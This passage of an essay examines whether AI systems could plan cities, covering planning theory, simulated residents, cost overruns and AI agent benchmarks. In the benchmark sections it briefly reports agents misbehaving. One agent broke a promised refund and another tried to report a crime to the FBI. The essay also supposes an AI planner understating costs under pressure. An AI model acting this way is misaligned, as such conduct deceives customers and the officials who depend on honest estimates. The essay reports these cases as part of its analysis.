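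Mushkani (2025), in *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities*, proposes a more flexible method. Residents would spend several months discussing what counts as reasonable. Software would then check an AI system's proposals against the residents' conclusions, local bylaws and earlier rulings, and penalise any that fell short. If a system proposed sending traffic through poor neighbourhoods, for example, the software would flag the unequal burden and the system would have to revise the plan. Mushkani has not tested the idea, and a court could still disagree with the residents.

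The better reply is that human teams have to interpret the same legal wording. No law firm can guarantee that an inspector will judge the traffic from the closed road to be less than severe. As with missing site data, an AI system only has to do as well as a skilled team, which would plan for several possible rulings.

Suppose the road project has to pass six stages and has a 90% chance of passing each. If the stages are independent, the chance of passing all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Now suppose the team prepares fallbacks. If the inspector rejects the closure of the road, one lane can stay open. If the minister refuses to let the council take a certain plot, the tram line can bend around it. If these fallbacks prevent half of the failures at each stage, the chance of passing each stage rises to 95%, and the chance of passing all six to 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

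The stages are not independent, because a poor traffic study could cause trouble at several of them. Fallbacks can also interfere with each other. For example, the open lane may take up the space that the tram line needs to get around the plot. Finding combinations that work is an ordinary planning problem, and AI systems are fairly good at those. The 90% estimate is the uncertain part. A local solicitor may know from experience how the council's planning committee treats road closures. An AI system could read every decision the committee has published, but nobody has yet shown that this makes its estimates as good as the solicitor's.

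### Who may decide and who must sign

In February 2026 Benjamin Webb refused permission to turn part of a garage in Bristol into an office. Webb (2026) signed the *S62A 2025 0144 Decision Notice and Statement of reasons* as "A person appointed by the Secretary of State". The power to refuse comes from that appointment, not from the professional qualifications Webb also lists.

The government can change who holds such powers without anyone's skills changing. Since 31 October 2026, planning officers in England have been able to decide simple applications without waiting for a committee of councillors, according to OKdiario. Parliament could in principle let software decide some of them. For now, a qualified officer must review and approve every assessment by the new AI tool, according to Inside Housing's *Government unveils two new AI tools to help modernise England's planning system*.

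Similar rules apply to the people who submit plans. Mid Devon District Council's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions* accepts AI-assisted evidence if a competent professional fully endorses it. The Planning Inspectorate, which decides appeals, expects each expert who used AI to make a separate declaration, as Haycock explains. The professional, not the software company, is liable for the AI's mistakes, according to the RICS Land Journal, a magazine from the surveyors' professional body.

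Planning can still be end to end if a professional signs it, provided that the professional only checks the work. A test of Premise 3 could therefore record every change professionals make before signing, and have other experts look for mistakes the professionals missed.

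## Goals, residents and unwritten knowledge

A professional who signs a plan can check it against the building code, but building codes don't specify whether a street should have a tram or a park. Premise 4 of the feasibility argument was that the city can state its goals well enough for someone to plan for them. Writers on planning and economics criticized this idea decades before language models existed, and most of their criticisms apply to human planners too.

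### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, tried to explain why Americans were protesting against city planners and highway engineers, after their professions had paved the streets and brought clean water to almost every building. Their answer was that the professions had finished the easy work. The problems that remained, such as where to put a motorway, were "wicked", by which they meant tricky, not evil. A "tame" problem, such as finding checkmate in five moves, has a clear aim, and anyone who knows the rules can tell whether a player has achieved it. Applied to a city's brief, their argument runs:

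1. A planner can work from a brief alone only if it contains all the information the problem requires.
2. Which information the problem requires depends on which solutions the planner is considering.
3. Nobody can list every possible solution in advance.
4. Therefore, no city can write a complete brief.

Suppose residents complain about congestion on the high street. A planner considering widening the road needs traffic counts. One considering buses needs to know where passengers want to go, and one who suspects that people drive because they can't afford to live near their jobs needs data on rents.

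Rittel and Webber thought that mathematical optimisation could not help with the wicked part of a planning problem, which is deciding which designs to consider and how to score them. Someone has to make those decisions before optimisation can begin. CityPlanner, for example, could start searching only after its makers had chosen the weights for facilities, demand and cost.

Rittel and Webber's "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" lists ten properties of wicked problems. Some are serious obstacles only for a planner that must finish the plan before anyone acts on it, while others affect any planner.

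| Property | Example in a town | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| No definitive formulation | Congestion may be a problem of roads, buses or rents | A planner that must finish first |
| No stopping rule | Planners stop when they run out of time or money | A planner that must finish first |
| Solutions are good or bad, not true or false | Shopkeepers and cyclists judge the same street differently | Any planner |
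| No immediate or final test | A new road affects where people live decades later | Any planner |
| Every attempt has lasting consequences | Nobody can build a motorway just to try it out | Any planner |
| No complete list of solutions | Someone suggests a ferry after years of work on a bridge | A planner that must finish first |
| Each problem is essentially unique | A metro that works in one city may not suit commuters in another | Any planner |
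| Each problem is a symptom of another | High rents near offices cause long drives | Any planner |
| The explanation determines the solution | "Too few lanes" and "too few buses" lead to different plans | Any planner |
| The planner has no right to be wrong | Residents have to live with the mistakes | Any planner |

A planner that works in stages can show residents a draft, learn from their objections that the real problem is rent, and add an option nobody had thought of. Rittel and Webber themselves recommended planning as a process of argument, in which participants gradually form a picture of both the problem and the solution. An AI agent could take part in such a process and redraw the plan after every meeting.

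Working in stages can also make the larger problem harder to solve. Better traffic lights, for example, might ease congestion just enough to end support for a tram.

An AI system only has to match a skilled team, and the properties that limit any planner also apply to that team. The argument therefore rules out software that plans a whole city from a brief without asking questions, but it gives no reason to think that people would do better under the same conditions.

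### What only residents know

Asking residents questions helps only if they can answer. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no central authority could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns particular times and places. A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together things whose differences in location and quality may matter. Hayek added that only individuals know how important their aims are to them.

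The argument carries over to a neighbourhood:

1. A good plan depends on what residents know about the place and about their own wants.
2. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into words, or changes too fast for anyone to collect.
3. A central planner can use only what somebody has collected.
4. Therefore, a central planner, whether human or AI, will miss much of what a good plan depends on.

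Hayek's alternative was the price system, which lets people respond to a shortage of tin without knowing its cause. LKAB does something similar when it lets homeowners choose between a new house and money, since their choices reveal what they want. But people don't buy streets or public parks individually, so someone has to plan them.

*Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) gives the example of Brasília, the capital that Brazil began building in the late 1950s on an empty plateau nearly 1,000 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro. The state owned all the land, and the planners put homes, offices and traffic in separate zones. Each *superquadra*, a group of apartment buildings with about 360 flats, had its own nursery and primary school, and the city had 25 square metres of green space per resident. The plan would probably have scored high on a formula that rewards nearby schools and parks, like the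 one in the Tsinghua experiment.

But residents missed the crowded streets and squares where people in other Brazilian cities ran into their friends. They complained that Brasília had no street corners and coined the word *brasilite* (roughly "Brasília-itis") for the effect of living there. The anthropologist James Holston asked a class of nine-year-olds, most of whom lived in the superquadra, to draw a home, and every child drew a detached house with a pitched roof. Scott concedes that this may just be how children learn to draw houses, and that residents liked the city's public facilities and its safety for children.

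The planners had also assumed that the more than 60,000 workers who built the city would leave afterwards. Many instead occupied land, built houses and campaigned for services and legal title. By 1980, 75% of the population lived in settlements that the planners had not anticipated, while the planned city had less than half of its intended 557,000 residents.

Brasília is good evidence that planning without local knowledge causes problems, but weaker evidence that planners can't obtain that knowledge. The planners could have foreseen without any tacit knowledge that the workers who built the city would want somewhere to live. They also meant to change how Brazilians lived, so a survey of existing habits might not have altered the design.

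The writer Jane Jacobs, whose criticism of city planning Scott also discusses, describes a harder case. The owner of a delicatessen on her street in Manhattan kept neighbours' keys in a drawer for their visitors to collect. No land-use map shows this service, and the neighbours might not think to mention it to a planner who proposed moving the shop.

### Recording local knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case. Software can digitise old records, extract know-how from recordings of skilled people at work, and find patterns in data that no person could list. Head office can then use knowledge that once stayed with a shopkeeper. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each store would stock.

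Their model has a head office and N local managers, each of whom runs one asset, such as a café. If local knowledge can travel, central ownership is sure to create more value when

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

where λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, K is the number of assets that head office can keep track of, and α is the share of the effort's value that a manager could obtain without head office. With 100 managers and α = 0.2, the threshold for λ is about 2.4 if head office can follow 50 assets, but only about 1.2 if it can follow all 100. AI makes central control more attractive by raising K.

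Streets depend heavily on one another, since closing one sends traffic into the next, so λ may be high for a city. But the model treats the benefits as a single total that the parties divide among themselves, and a town weighing parking against playgrounds has no such total.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that AI could also spread expertise outwards. A residents' association might then run its own traffic model instead of describing its street to the town hall. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines may never learn people's preferences perfectly, especially unusual ones.

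Better recording helps little if people give misleading answers. Homeowners who expect more compensation for a beloved house have a reason to exaggerate their attachment to it, and residents may overstate how often they would use a bus that somebody else pays for. Planners can often compare answers with behaviour, such as ticket sales, but they have no such data for a route that doesn't exist yet.

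People sometimes have no preference to report. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023), a column republished by Addis Fortune, the economist Daron Acemoglu observes that Hayek was concerned with how people create information as much as with how they use it. Someone who has never thought about trams may form an opinion only after seeing a drawing that shows one passing their bedroom window.

The way planners present a proposal can also affect what people say about it. In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) recruited 200 people online to play citizens of a fictional city. They told them about a street redesign with new bike lanes and greenery and less parking, adapted from a real project in Lausanne, Switzerland. Some participants read text with pictures, while others got the same facts from a narrated 360-degree video. Those who watched the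 video remembered more and gave more positive feedback when they discussed the project with two AI guides. However, the participants had no stake in the street. In an earlier study that Hausladen and colleagues cite, an immersive display of a park design increased engagement but did not change the result of a ballot in which 1,302 residents voted.

People may form some of their wishes in response to a proposal. A complete record of what they wanted beforehand would omit those wishes, so a planner would have to make proposals to discover them. Human planners already do this, which is one reason Kiruna's residents can comment on both a draft plan and its revision.

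### Three groups and one street

Even residents who know exactly what they want may disagree. Suppose a town has to choose between a tram, a park and more parking for its high street. Three groups of equal size rank the designs as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | Parking | Tram | Park |
| Commuters | Tram | Park | Parking |
| Families | Park | Parking | Tram |

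Shopkeepers and families prefer parking to the tram, so parking beats the tram by two groups to one. Shopkeepers and commuters prefer the tram to the park, so the tram beats the park by the same margin. But commuters and families prefer the park to parking, so the park beats parking. Whichever design the town picks, two thirds of its residents would prefer the same alternative. This is known as Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

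The council could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining design. If the first vote is between the tram and the park, the tram wins and then loses to parking. If it is between parking and the tram, the park wins in the end, and if it is between the park and parking, the tram does. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the design. Awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help either, since each design gets three points.

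For a planner, the example supports the following argument:

1. A single best plan would have to follow from what the groups want and from the facts about the city.
2. What the groups want can form a cycle, in which every design loses to another.
3. Further facts do not break the cycle if everyone already agrees on what each design would do.
4. Therefore, there may be no single best plan for a planner to find.

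Measuring how strongly each group feels could break the tie, but somebody would have to decide how to compare one person's feelings with another's. Measuring by how much people would pay, for instance, would give rich residents more influence. Rittel and Webber wrote that no theory determines which distribution of benefits is best for a society, and suspected that there is no objective measure of a diverse society's welfare.

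Planning is still possible. Many choices have a clear majority behind them, and when one doesn't, councils reach a decision by following a procedure that people accept. If no option has majority support, a skilled team can't find a winner any more than an AI system can. But a planner that presents the tram as the correct answer has taken the commuters' side, and that decision belongs to someone with the legal authority to make it.

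### Residents played by language models

Consulting thousands of people on every draft is slow and expensive, so some researchers have had language models play the residents. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, describe such a system for two Beijing districts, Huilongguan and Dahongmen. Each has more than 70,000 inhabitants and 42 areas that the planner treats as vacant. The system works in four steps:

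1. GPT-3.5 plays 1,000 residents in each district, with ages, education and family sizes based on census data. Each resident lists the three to five land uses that he or she needs most.
2. GPT-4 plays the planner. It studies a map and gives each vacant area one of eight uses, such as a school, a clinic or a park.
3. Neighbours discuss the plan for three rounds. Fifty of them speak in each round, and the rest receive a summary.
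4. The planner revises the plan after the discussion.

Zhou and colleagues measure satisfaction as the share of a resident's listed needs that the plan provides within 500 metres of home, averaged over all residents. A resident who lists a school, a clinic, a park and an office, and has all but the office nearby, scores 0.75. The system scored 0.787 in Huilongguan and 0.778 in Dahongmen, compared with 0.650 and 0.631 for professional planners. Discussion seems to have helped, since satisfaction in Huilongguan rose from 0.738 with one round to 0.787 with three.

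These scores show that the planner responded to the comments it received, but they are poor evidence that real residents would be happier. The same simulated residents commented on the plan and supplied the wish lists that determined its score, while the human planners worked without their comments. The evaluation did not include anyone who lives in the districts. *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* (2024) states that simulated residents do not necessarily mirror the real world and should not replace people. *LiPUP-MA* (2024) presents a similar system as a decision aid whose plans the affected communities would still have to validate.

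Yong and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's satisfaction ratings in Intelli-Planner with people's ratings on 50 samples. The model's ratings exactly matched those of planning professors 84% of the time and those of residents 86% of the time. However, the researchers asked people whether they endorsed the model's reasoning, and people could find a reason for liking a park plausible even if the model was wrong about who would like it.

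Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, ran a stricter test. They compared eight language models with 843 Americans who had rated their support for affordable housing on a four-point scale, once for a site two miles from home and once for a site an eighth of a mile away. They measured how each person's support changed from the distant site to the near one, then compared homeowners with renters, giving equal weight to Democrats, Republicans and independents. Among the human respondents, the change was 0.285 points more negative for owners than for renters. The closest model, Qwen 2.5 14B, gave a difference of 0.242.

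Despite that apparent success, the model got the groups behind the average wrong. It understated the difference between owners and renters among Republicans and exaggerated it among independents. Its answers within a typical group varied only about a tenth as much as people's did. Reversing the order of the questions shifted the difference by 0.367 points, more than the effect the researchers were trying to measure. All eight models are small and old by 2026 standards, so larger ones may do better.

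In other tests, simulated people have been too varied. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared real and simulated choices in 78 design tasks and found that the most popular option was the same in 53% of the tasks. People tended to have clear favourites, while the models usually spread their choices more evenly. In a few tasks, however, people were evenly divided and the models all chose the same option. A planner therefore can't correct simulated answers just by adding or removing disagreement.

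A more promising method starts from real individuals. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), each simulated resident of Baltimore is based on one real person's profile and answers to a 2025 survey, and then responds to new questions. This gives the model far more information than a party and a type of housing. The method still requires a real survey first, and a person's old answers may not show how they will react to a new tram.

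Planners are also exploring AI for more modest purposes. Northeastern Global News' *AI is helping design cities. How should urban planners proceed?* (2026) lists flood prevention, pictures of future neighbourhoods and communication with the public. Carlo Ratti, an architect and MIT professor, thinks AI can show on a large scale where a city fails people, but he wants citizens to remain the city's designers. In a November 2026 interview summarised in MIT News' *Cities are changing — and architects must adapt*, Ratti says many of the best ideas about cities came from people disagreeing in the same room. He worries that those encounters could disappear if software agents negotiate on people's behalf. A discussion among simulated residents carries the same risk if it replaces a public meeting, and Cai and colleagues' results suggest it might also contain too little disagreement.

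Simulated residents could still be useful for finding objections before a meeting. If one complains that the new school has no safe crossing, the planner can check the drawing, whether or not a real resident would have made the same complaint. The simulation becomes misleading when the planner counts the complaints and reports the total as public opinion.

### Options or a single answer

A council can ask different things of a planner depending on how much it has already decided. Once the council has chosen to build a tram, engineers can calculate how large the drains beneath it must be, and the planner should give that answer. Before the council chooses, the planner can describe what each design would do, what it would cost and who would be worse off.

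The planner can also discard some designs without asking anyone. Suppose a fourth design for the high street costs more than the parking design, has fewer spaces, slows traffic and adds no greenery. If those are the only things people care about, every group would prefer the parking design, so the planner can drop the fourth. The tram, the park and the parking design each have an advantage that the others lack, so all three should stay on the list.

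In a real town the list would be too long to read. Kiruna's planners, for example, had to recommend which buildings of historic interest to keep and which to demolish. With 20 buildings, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. An AI system could calculate the cost of each, but councillors couldn't compare them all. The planner therefore has to ask questions that eliminate many combinations at once, such as whether the town would ever pay more than 50 million kronor to save a single building.

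Choosing the questions and the shortlist gives the planner some power over the result, as setting the order of the votes did in the high street example. One safeguard is to shortlist the best design the planner can find for each group and publish the reasons for dropping the rest. Human planning offices also have this power and need the same safeguards.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong if it means that a city can write down everything it wants at the start. A weaker, more plausible version is that officials and residents can answer questions, react to drafts and choose between worked-out options. The planning can still be end to end, because choosing between finished designs isn't designing. Brooks's clients also question the design of the dialysis ward and change their requirements. If testers allowed no such exchange and demanded one finished plan from a one-page brief, they would be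 measuring how well the planner guesses the council's politics.

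## Projects that last years: the record of human teams and of AI agents

After a council chooses a worked-out design, somebody has to keep it usable for a decade or more while prices rise, contractors go bankrupt and the ground moves. Premise 5 of the feasibility argument was that the planner can keep the plan coherent and revise it over years. Human teams have a long record on such projects, and their forecasts in particular have been poor. The evidence on AI agents mostly covers far shorter tasks.

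### How large projects turn out

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies very large projects, has collected the best-known data on their outcomes. His 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, *How Big Things Get Done*, draws on more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, from solar farms to Olympic Games. Of these, 47.9% came in on or under budget, 8.5% were also on time, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

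The averages below leave out inflation and start from the budget at the final decision to go ahead.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Share with an overrun of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% |
| Buildings | 62% | 39% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% |
| Tunnels | 37% | 28% |
| Bridges | 26% | 21% |
| Water | 20% | 13% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |

The biggest projects do worse. According to Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), nine out of ten megaprojects go over budget, and the rate has not improved in the 70 years for which comparable data exist. The Channel Tunnel cost 80% more than planned, Denver's airport 200% more and the Sydney Opera House 1,400% more.

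Benefits tend to fall short as well. Flyvbjerg's *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports that 12 urban rail projects cost on average 40.3% more than forecast and carried 47.8% less traffic. Suppose a council approves a metro because it expects benefits worth 1.5 times the cost. If the metro performs like the average of those 12, and its benefits shrink in line with its traffic, those benefits will be worth only about 0.56 times its cost (1.5 × 0.522 / 1.403).

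An AI planner that only has to match a skilled team therefore doesn't need to forecast costs to within 10%. But an overrun is more a sign of a bad forecast than of a bad plan. The Sydney Opera House went far over budget, and few people would now call it a mistake. The teams behind these projects also finished them, often after many years of changes to the design, budget and staff, and that persistence is harder to match than their forecasts.

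### Optimism and deliberate understatement

People underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they gain nothing by it. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and took 55. Psychologists call this optimism bias. It arises partly because people imagine the steps of their own project going well and don't look at how long similar projects took others.

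Promoters of public works can also understate costs on purpose, because a cheap project is easier to get approved. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in 2013 that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation, and his *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) lists it along with optimism bias.

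Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a low cost forecast was an honest mistake or a deliberate understatement. When Eurotunnel, the private owner of the Channel Tunnel, sold shares to the public, it told investors that 10% "would be a reasonable allowance" for unforeseen construction costs. The managers may have believed this, or they may have understated the costs because they needed the money. Flyvbjerg suspects deliberate understatement in many such cases, since forecasters who made honest mistakes should have learned from them over 70 years.

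An AI system may underestimate costs even though it has no career to protect. It has learned to write budgets from documents whose authors may have been optimistic or dishonest, and its client may want a low number. If a mayor asks the system to try again until its estimate for the tram is below £300 million, it may produce such an estimate even if the tram would cost more.

### Correcting an estimate with past projects

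Reference class forecasting corrects for both problems without requiring the forecaster to tell them apart. A forecaster finds a group of similar finished projects, works out how far each one missed its budget, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly. The method ignores the details of the new project, an approach the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the outside view.

Flyvbjerg describes an early use of it in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). Planners of a second tram line in Edinburgh had a base estimate of £255 million. They added £64 million for contingencies, or about 25%, which made roughly £320 million. But half of the comparable rail projects had gone over their base estimate by more than 40%, and a fifth had gone over by more than 57%. The corrected budgets were therefore:

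- 255 × 1.40 = £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget
- 255 × 1.57 = £400 million for an 80% chance

With their own figure, the planners had less than an even chance of success. Neither forecast can be compared directly with the £776 million cost of the tram that opened in 2014, because Edinburgh had by then combined parts of two planned lines.

A city project mixes several types of work. Suppose a district's budget is £600 million for buildings, £300 million for rail and £100 million for roads. With the average overruns in the table, the corrected total is 600 × 1.62 + 300 × 1.39 + 100 × 1.16, or about £1.5 billion instead of £1 billion. Someone has to decide which past projects are similar enough to use for comparison, and for Kiruna there are hardly any, because few towns of its size have moved. Contractors who know about the correction may also be tempted to spend the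 extra money.

An AI planner could apply this method to every line of a budget in minutes. It would need data on finished projects more than intelligence, and it might beat many human teams because nobody has a reason to stop it from using the outside view.

### Disputes about the data

The size of a cost overrun depends heavily on which budget it is measured from. For Boston's Big Dig, a road tunnel under the city centre, Flyvbjerg gives 275% in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* and 220% in the later *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*. Critics such as Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018), object to using the budget from the decision to build, because much of the design comes later. If a city then adds two stations to a planned rail line, the extra cost counts as an overrun even though the estimate for the original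 line may have been right.

*Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) partly supports this objection. Among 78 Dutch projects, underruns were about as common as overruns, the average overrun was 16.5%, and most of the increase came between the decision to build and the start of construction. The paper also attributes much of the disagreement between studies to whether researchers adjust for inflation. But rail also did badly in a South Korean study that the paper cites, where overruns averaged 48% across 16 rail projects, compared with 11% across 138 road projects.

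Outsiders can't check how Flyvbjerg's team selected and coded all 16,000 projects, because the full database is not public. *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) also explains part of the pattern without assuming that anyone biased the estimates. Suppose two tram designs would each really cost £100 million, and an honest estimator is equally likely to put each at £80 million or £120 million. The council picks the one with the lower estimate. There is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is £80 million, so the chosen estimate averages 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 120 = £90 million. The council then pays £100 million and appears to have been misled, although neither estimate was biased.

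This effect grows with the number of designs. With ten, at least one estimate will almost certainly be £80 million, and the expected overrun is close to 25%. An AI planner that compares thousands of layouts will tend to select those whose costs it has underestimated, so it needs this kind of correction even more than people do.

Even allowing for these objections, human forecasts don't look good. But a fair comparison between an AI planner and a human team has to use the same budget date, scope and treatment of inflation for both.

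### How METR measures AI agents

There is no comparable database of AI projects. The best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can handle is the time horizon, which comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, experts estimate the time instead.
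2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success declines. With h = 4 hours and b = 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, and the agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

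The estimates below for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 revision of its tasks. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
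| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Roughly 16 hours | – |

The horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. According to METR's revised figures, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

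The evidence for the last rows of the table is weak. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If an agent solves nearly all the tasks, METR cannot tell at what task length it would start to fail. In January 2026 the set had 228 tasks, of which 31 were at least eight hours long, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR concluded that it would have to build much longer tasks.

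The tasks are also mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the answer. The human professionals had no background knowledge of the projects, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new freelancer two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less. METR found similar growth in other fields but at very different levels, and agents did worse on messier tasks.

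A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. No one yet knows how steeply difficulty rises between tasks that take a month and tasks that take a year.

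In November 2026, METR replaced its time horizon chart with a version that adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving on tasks that a program can check but were weaker on work that required judgement. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

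### Agents on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at research tasks that the company's own staff give them. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

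In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts that extend METR's trend give lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of that gap arises because METR's lengths are based on freelancers' times, and a freelancer can take up to ten times as long as an expert in the field. The remaining factor of three or four presumably comes from the unclear requests, missing context and awkward systems of ordinary work, which a town hall has too.

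*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The projects had taken people a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of about 29. Human reviewers compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. The models tested then are now more than a year old, so current ones probably do much better.

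The index is more relevant to city planning than a coding test is, because it includes architecture and people judge each result as a whole. But each project has a complete brief and a single client, and the agent never has to deal with later changes, such as the client running out of money after two years.

### Teams of agents and simulated businesses

Agents can also divide a large job among themselves. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The finished system starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows and login screen.

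This experiment weakens one objection to AI planners, that no model can hold so much material in memory. The subagents divided the work, and testing and review helped make the pieces fit. A city plan also has thousands of interdependent parts, but its size alone probably wouldn't prevent such a team from producing it.

But the job took only eight days, too little time for circumstances to change much. Business simulations cover longer periods. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. None of these tasks is hard alone, and the benchmark measures whether the agent can keep doing them for months of simulated time.

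Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that broke down. In one, the agent tried to restock before a delivery had arrived, decided that the business had failed, and declared it closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of the account, it tried to report a crime to the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and the model's short-term memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would not have prevented them.

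Later models have been much steadier. In late 2025 Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, released a harder version that covers a full simulated year and includes late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500, and a few months later Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, far more than either model made.

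Opus 4.6 had instructions to do whatever it took to increase its balance, and it promised a customer a refund and then didn't send it. An AI planner told to keep a budget low might understate costs, much as a human promoter does.

A simulated year of running vending machines passes in hours, and a failed run wastes only computing time. The simulation also follows fixed rules written by its programmers, while a city's planners may have to deal with a change in the law partway through or an ore body under the city that turns out to be larger than anyone thought.

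### From days to years

The optimistic argument is that the trend will continue. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times Mythos Preview's 16 hours, or about seven doublings. Five working years for one person is 10,000 hours, or just over nine doublings. The table shows how long these doublings would take from spring 2026 at each of METR's doubling times.

| Length of task | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
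|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 5 working years | 2.3 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |

Even the slowest trend therefore reaches a five-year task in 2031. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the fastest trend, current growth of about ten times a year, will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies already devote a large share of their computing power to reinforcement learning and can't raise that share much further. These dates also assume a 50% success rate on clean software tasks, while work on a town is messier and would call for a higher success rate.

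METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they could easily be divided among many people. In the tasks it does count as long, each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. Coordinating the pieces of a city plan is a task of this kind. This is a difficulty for Ngo's claim that long projects almost always split into shorter ones, which would mean that agents don't need a horizon of years.

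Splitting a project into stages also requires an agent to be reliable at each one. If there are ten stages in a row, each so hard that the agent succeeds only half the time, its chance of completing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000.

The more steps in a plan depend on one another, the more reliable the planner must be at each one. Suppose a plan has 200 such steps and the planner gets each right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the plan, the chance of success is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

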